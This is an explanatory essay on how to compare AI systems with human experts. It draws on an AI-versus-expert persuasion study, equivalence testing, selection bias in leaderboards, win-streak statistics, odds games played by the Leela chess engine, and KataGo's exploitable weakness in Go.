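*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares how well leading language models and human experts change people's minds. In four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations. A program randomly assigned each person to an AI persuader, a human persuader or, as a control, an AI that discussed something neutral. Nobody told participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

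The human persuaders included ordinary people recruited through Prolific, winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, 56 world championship debaters and 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 persuasive conversations in their careers. They earned £140 an hour and received the issues a week in advance. The debaters had about five practice conversations each. Experts could also win cash bonuses of £1,000. Many persuaders held several conversations in a row but did no worse in the later ones, so fatigue probably doesn't explain the results below.

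In the first three experiments, persuaders argued for one of ten positions on British policy, typically for 14 minutes. The people they talked to rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. In the first two experiments, AI moved these ratings by 13.9 points more than the control conversation did. The other persuaders moved them less:

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds between messages | Points behind AI |
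|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 294 | under 1 | – |
| Debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| Canvassers | – | – | 5.9 |
| AI held to human length and speed | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |

The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI, review their own results and see what the AI would have written at key moments. The results before and after coaching come from separate experiments, so the difference between 6.0 and 4.1 isn't a reliable measure of how much the coaching helped.

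The last row shows that the AI's lead depended on writing quickly and at length. When held to the debaters' pace, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 percent. The speed limit affected other things besides the number of claims, so the experiment doesn't prove that the claims themselves persuaded people.

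In the fourth experiment, people received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children, a charity the canvassers' firm had raised money for over seven years. Compared with the control conversation, the canvassers raised average donations by 6.6 pence and Claude Opus 4.6 raised them by 21.3 pence. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the AI as more than three times as effective. The gap of 14.7 pence is well established (interval 11.3 to 18.1), but the ratio is less certain because the canvassers' own effect could be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. If the gap stayed at 14.7 pence, the AI would be about 11 times as effective as the canvassers at the low end of that range and 2.3 times as effective at the high end.

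Most of the effect on opinions faded. Among 2,782 people who answered again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which left AI 1.5 points ahead. After about four and a half months, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

The paper's title claim is well supported as a claim about averages. In text conversations with strangers, the models persuaded better than the average member of each expert group. The claim probably also holds for most of the debaters, because Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the debaters differed little from one another.

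The paper also reports that no individual human persuader exceeded AI, but this is harder to establish because the debaters averaged only about 18 conversations each. If the results of single conversations have a standard deviation of 20 points, an average over 18 of them is uncertain by about 9 points either way, which is more than AI's lead. One or two of the debaters could be as persuasive as AI, and we could not tell from this data.

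The experiments did not test teams with their usual tools. Persuaders worked alone, could not paste in prepared text and could not type while waiting for a reply. The researchers acknowledge that these rules may have slowed people down. Coached debaters studied the AI but never argued against it in front of the same audience, where knowing its weaknesses would have helped them most. Hackenburg's talk on the research, *Can AI Out-Argue a World Champion?* (2026), was subtitled "The Science of Superhuman Persuasion". The paper's title is more exact because it names both the experts and the medium.

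### Finding no difference, and showing parity

Coached debaters and the AI held to human speed were equally persuasive, with a difference of 0.0 points (95 percent interval −1.7 to 1.6). An ordinary significance test checks whether a result would be surprising if there were no true difference, and this one would not be. But a very small study would usually produce an unsurprising result too, even if one side were much better.

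An equivalence test requires researchers to provide evidence for a claim of parity. They first choose a margin, the largest difference they would treat as negligible. They then test whether they can rule out each of two possibilities, that the system is worse than people by at least the margin and that it is better by at least the margin. If they can rule out both at the 5 percent level, they have evidence of parity within the margin. Checking whether the whole 90 percent confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin gives the same answer.

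Here are two real results and an invented one:

| Comparison | Difference | 90% interval | Margin | Ordinary test | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coached debaters and slowed AI | 0.0 | −1.4 to 1.4 | 2 | No difference found | Parity shown |
| Metaculus bot team and Pros, summer 2026 | −0.26 | −5.6 to 5.0 | 3 | No difference found | Parity not shown |
| A very large invented study | 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 2 | Difference found | Parity shown |

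The margins here are only examples. In the forecasting tournament, a margin of 3 points would count forecasts that gave the actual outcome 60 and 58.2 percent as equally good. With a margin of 1 point, the debaters and the slowed AI would fail the equivalence test too. Researchers need to choose the margin before they see the data, because any result can pass if the margin is wide enough. In the invented study, both tests succeed, which means the difference is real but too small to matter.

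Earlier Metaculus results show how the ordinary significance test can mislead. *AI forecasting in 2026* lists bots 8.9 points behind Pros in the last quarter of 2024, with a p-value of 0.079. Reading this as parity would have been a mistake, because the Pros were clearly ahead in each of the next two quarters. An equivalence test would have prevented that reading, since the 90 percent interval for 2024 included the bots trailing by as much as about 17 points.

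The Forecasting Research Institute's finding of likely parity on ForecastBench also rests on an ordinary test. Showing parity takes a lot of data. If a system and a group of people are exactly equal, and each gets about half of yes-or-no questions right, each side still needs to answer about 1,700 questions for an 80 percent chance of showing that they are within 5 percentage points of each other.

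### Picking the best of many

A developer who tests many versions of a system and reports the best score will usually overstate how good that version is, because part of its lead will be luck.

Suppose ten versions of a model have true ratings with a standard deviation of 20 points, and each rating is measured with a random error whose standard deviation is 15 points. The standard deviation of the measured ratings is then √(20² + 15²) = 25 points. On average, the highest of the ten measured ratings will be about 38 points above the mean, and nearly 14 of those points will be luck. If all ten versions were equally good, luck alone would still put the highest about 23 points above the mean.

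*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a few favoured companies could privately test many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks language models by people's votes, and publish only the best result. In the paper's simulations, this could let a model family with a lower average score overtake a better one that entered only a single version.

Testing the chosen version again on new questions or opponents removes the effect of luck in the scores used to choose it. Hackenburg and colleagues did something similar in their donation experiment. They used Claude Opus 4.6, which had done best in their earlier experiments, but tested it on a new task with new conversations, so luck in the earlier experiments could not inflate the donation result.

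Luck also inflates the score of the expert who did best on a test, so a fair comparison with the best individual would mean choosing that person by earlier results or retesting the top scorer.

### What unbroken wins leave open

When a system wins every game, the results put a lower limit on its lead but no upper limit. If its chance of winning each game is p, its chance of winning 100 in a row is p¹⁰⁰. That comes to 5 percent when p is about 0.9705. By the Elo formula, the lead is then

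400 × log₁₀(0.9705 / 0.0295) ≈ 607 points

After 100 wins in 100 games, we can say with 95 percent confidence that the system is at least about 600 points ahead of its opponents. A system 3000 points ahead would almost certainly have produced the same record. With 1,000 straight wins, the lower limit rises to about 1,009 points, and raising it by another 400 points takes ten times as many games.

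When people always fail a task or lose to a system, their results can't be used to measure how far ahead the system is. Engine rating lists extend the scale with games between programs, but errors build up along the chain of comparisons. Handicaps can also be used to measure the lead, because they make games against people close again. If two players split 100 games evenly with no draws, the results determine the difference between their ratings to within about 70 points either way.

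### Engines that start a piece down

In an odds game, the stronger player starts without one or more pieces. Between 2020 and 2022, the engine Komodo played four grandmasters without one of its knights, with 15 minutes per side plus 10 seconds a move. Komodo lost all four matches, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM David Navara* (2024). In total, it scored 8 points in 27 games.

Leela Chess Zero, the project behind the engine Lc0, then had much better results with networks trained specifically for odds games. It reported an early one, an unofficial match against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, in *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024). The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who runs the odds bots on his home computers, reported others in Blass's forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025) and in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman,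 2025):

| Opponent | Leela plays without | Time per side | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenderman | Knight | 15 minutes + 10 seconds a move | 15 of 18 |
| Benjamin | Knight | Classical (slow) | 3.5 of 8 |
| Caruana | Knight | 3 minutes + 2 seconds | 8.5 of 9 |
| Nakamura | Knight | Blitz | 14 of 16 |
| Nakamura | Rook | 3 minutes + 2 seconds | 9.5 of 14 |

Joel Benjamin won his match, while Fabiano Caruana, then second in the world rankings, lost heavily. The difference probably reflects the time limits more than the players. Another grandmaster, Awonder Liang, played 14 games against Leela, which started without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports that all six of Liang's losses came in the ten games played at three minutes plus two seconds per move. He won one of the four slower games and drew the other three.

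At a tournament in Jerusalem in November 2025, Leela played slow games with a larger handicap, starting without a rook. Its opponents had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela played at blitz speed, in up to 12 games at once. It won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5 against players with an average FIDE rating of 2166. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) converts this into a performance rating of 2321, with a range of about 2220 to 2460 from chance alone. Most of the players were between 12 and 23 years old and may have been better than their ratings, in which case Leela's figure is too low.

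In blitz, the same bot, playing without a rook, scored 75 percent against grandmasters from the world's top 50, a performance rating of 2909. Slower games therefore lowered its performance rating by about 600 points.

Leela has since given even larger odds. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a challenge in which it played without its queen while its opponents lacked one knight. Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to finish ahead over 30 consecutive games. Several grandmasters failed before Jeffery Xiong, whose FIDE blitz rating is over 2700, won by 20 points to 14, with three minutes per side plus one second a move.

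To estimate Leela's lead from these results, we need to know how many rating points a piece is worth. Kaufman estimates that in slow games, Leela without a rook is an even match for a player rated about 2400, and Leela without a knight for one rated about 2600. He values a rook at about four pawns and a knight at about three, so the extra pawn of handicap lowers Leela's equivalent rating by roughly 200 points. If each of the knight's three pawns were also worth 200 points, Leela with all its pieces would be an even match for a player rated about 3200.

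That figure is very uncertain. With break-even ratings of 2450 and 2550, the same calculation would give 2850, and with 2350 and 2650 it would give 3550. The estimate for knight odds also rests on few slow games. A more reliable scale would need many games at several handicaps, with the same players and time limits. The results still give a lower limit on the lead, because an engine that can break even with a player while missing a knight must be stronger than that player when it has the knight.

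Playing well at odds is also partly a separate skill. According to *Search-contempt* (2025), searching more positions improved earlier Leela odds bots only up to a point. Beyond that, they played more like the strongest ordinary engines, which are weaker at odds. A new search method raised the bots' ratings against people online by about 150 points. Odds results can therefore improve without the engine getting better at ordinary chess, so Komodo's defeats and Leela's later wins don't measure how much engines improved in between.

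### When the margin is large

Once a system is far enough ahead of people, the details of the comparison may not seem to matter. If a chess engine would beat every human player, it makes little difference whether the testers chose average players or the world champion, or whether the players were tired.

In ordinary chess, this is largely right. In the forum thread *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, Kaufman says he is "pretty sure" that even the network trained for knight odds would win every ordinary game against any human, except perhaps for one draw in many thousands of games. One draw in 5,000 games would imply a lead of about 1600 rating points. The University at Buffalo's lecture notes suggest a lead of about 800 points, which would give the best human about two draws in every hundred games. With either lead, the computer would win a match.

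The claim that an AI system outperforms a team with its usual tools makes less sense in chess, because a modern grandmaster's usual tools include engines. If the team could use them during the game, the match would test one engine against another.

Studying an engine helps people beat or draw with it when it gives odds. *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy* describes how a player kept trying old opening lines until the bot followed one in which its missing knight mattered, and the player won. In the thread about Nakamura's rook-odds match, a player with a Lichess rating of 2082 says he drew five games and lost nine against the same bot, often locking the pawns and moving his king back and forth. The Elo formula predicts that he would score about 0.1 points in 14 games against a bot with a performance rating of 2909. He scored 2.5, partly because Leela readily allows a draw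 by repetition when it is well behind. Neither result shows that the same methods would work against an engine with all its pieces.

A large margin in normal play doesn't establish that a system would beat people who are free to study it. In Go, KataGo was roughly two stones better than the world's top player in normal play, but an amateur using the ring attack beat an earlier version even after giving it a nine-stone handicap. Measuring KataGo's lead in normal play more precisely would not have revealed that weakness.

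Chess engines could in principle have such a weakness too. Their long record against people makes this less likely, but KataGo's weakness went unnoticed for years. A better test of the claim for chess would be to train programs to look for a weakness and then have people try to exploit any they find.

AI's margin in persuasion is too small for this argument to apply. Coached debaters matched AI once it was held to their speed and message length. AI might lose much of its advantage in a spoken debate, where nobody can deliver 300 words in a second, although Hackenburg and colleagues point out that speech differs from text in many other ways.

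How much a hidden weakness matters also depends on who uses the system and for what. The ring attack hardly matters to a Go student who uses KataGo to review ordinary games. But if people could win money by beating KataGo, they would have a reason to learn the attack, and KataGo's strength against ordinary opponents would be a poor predictor of how often it would lose.
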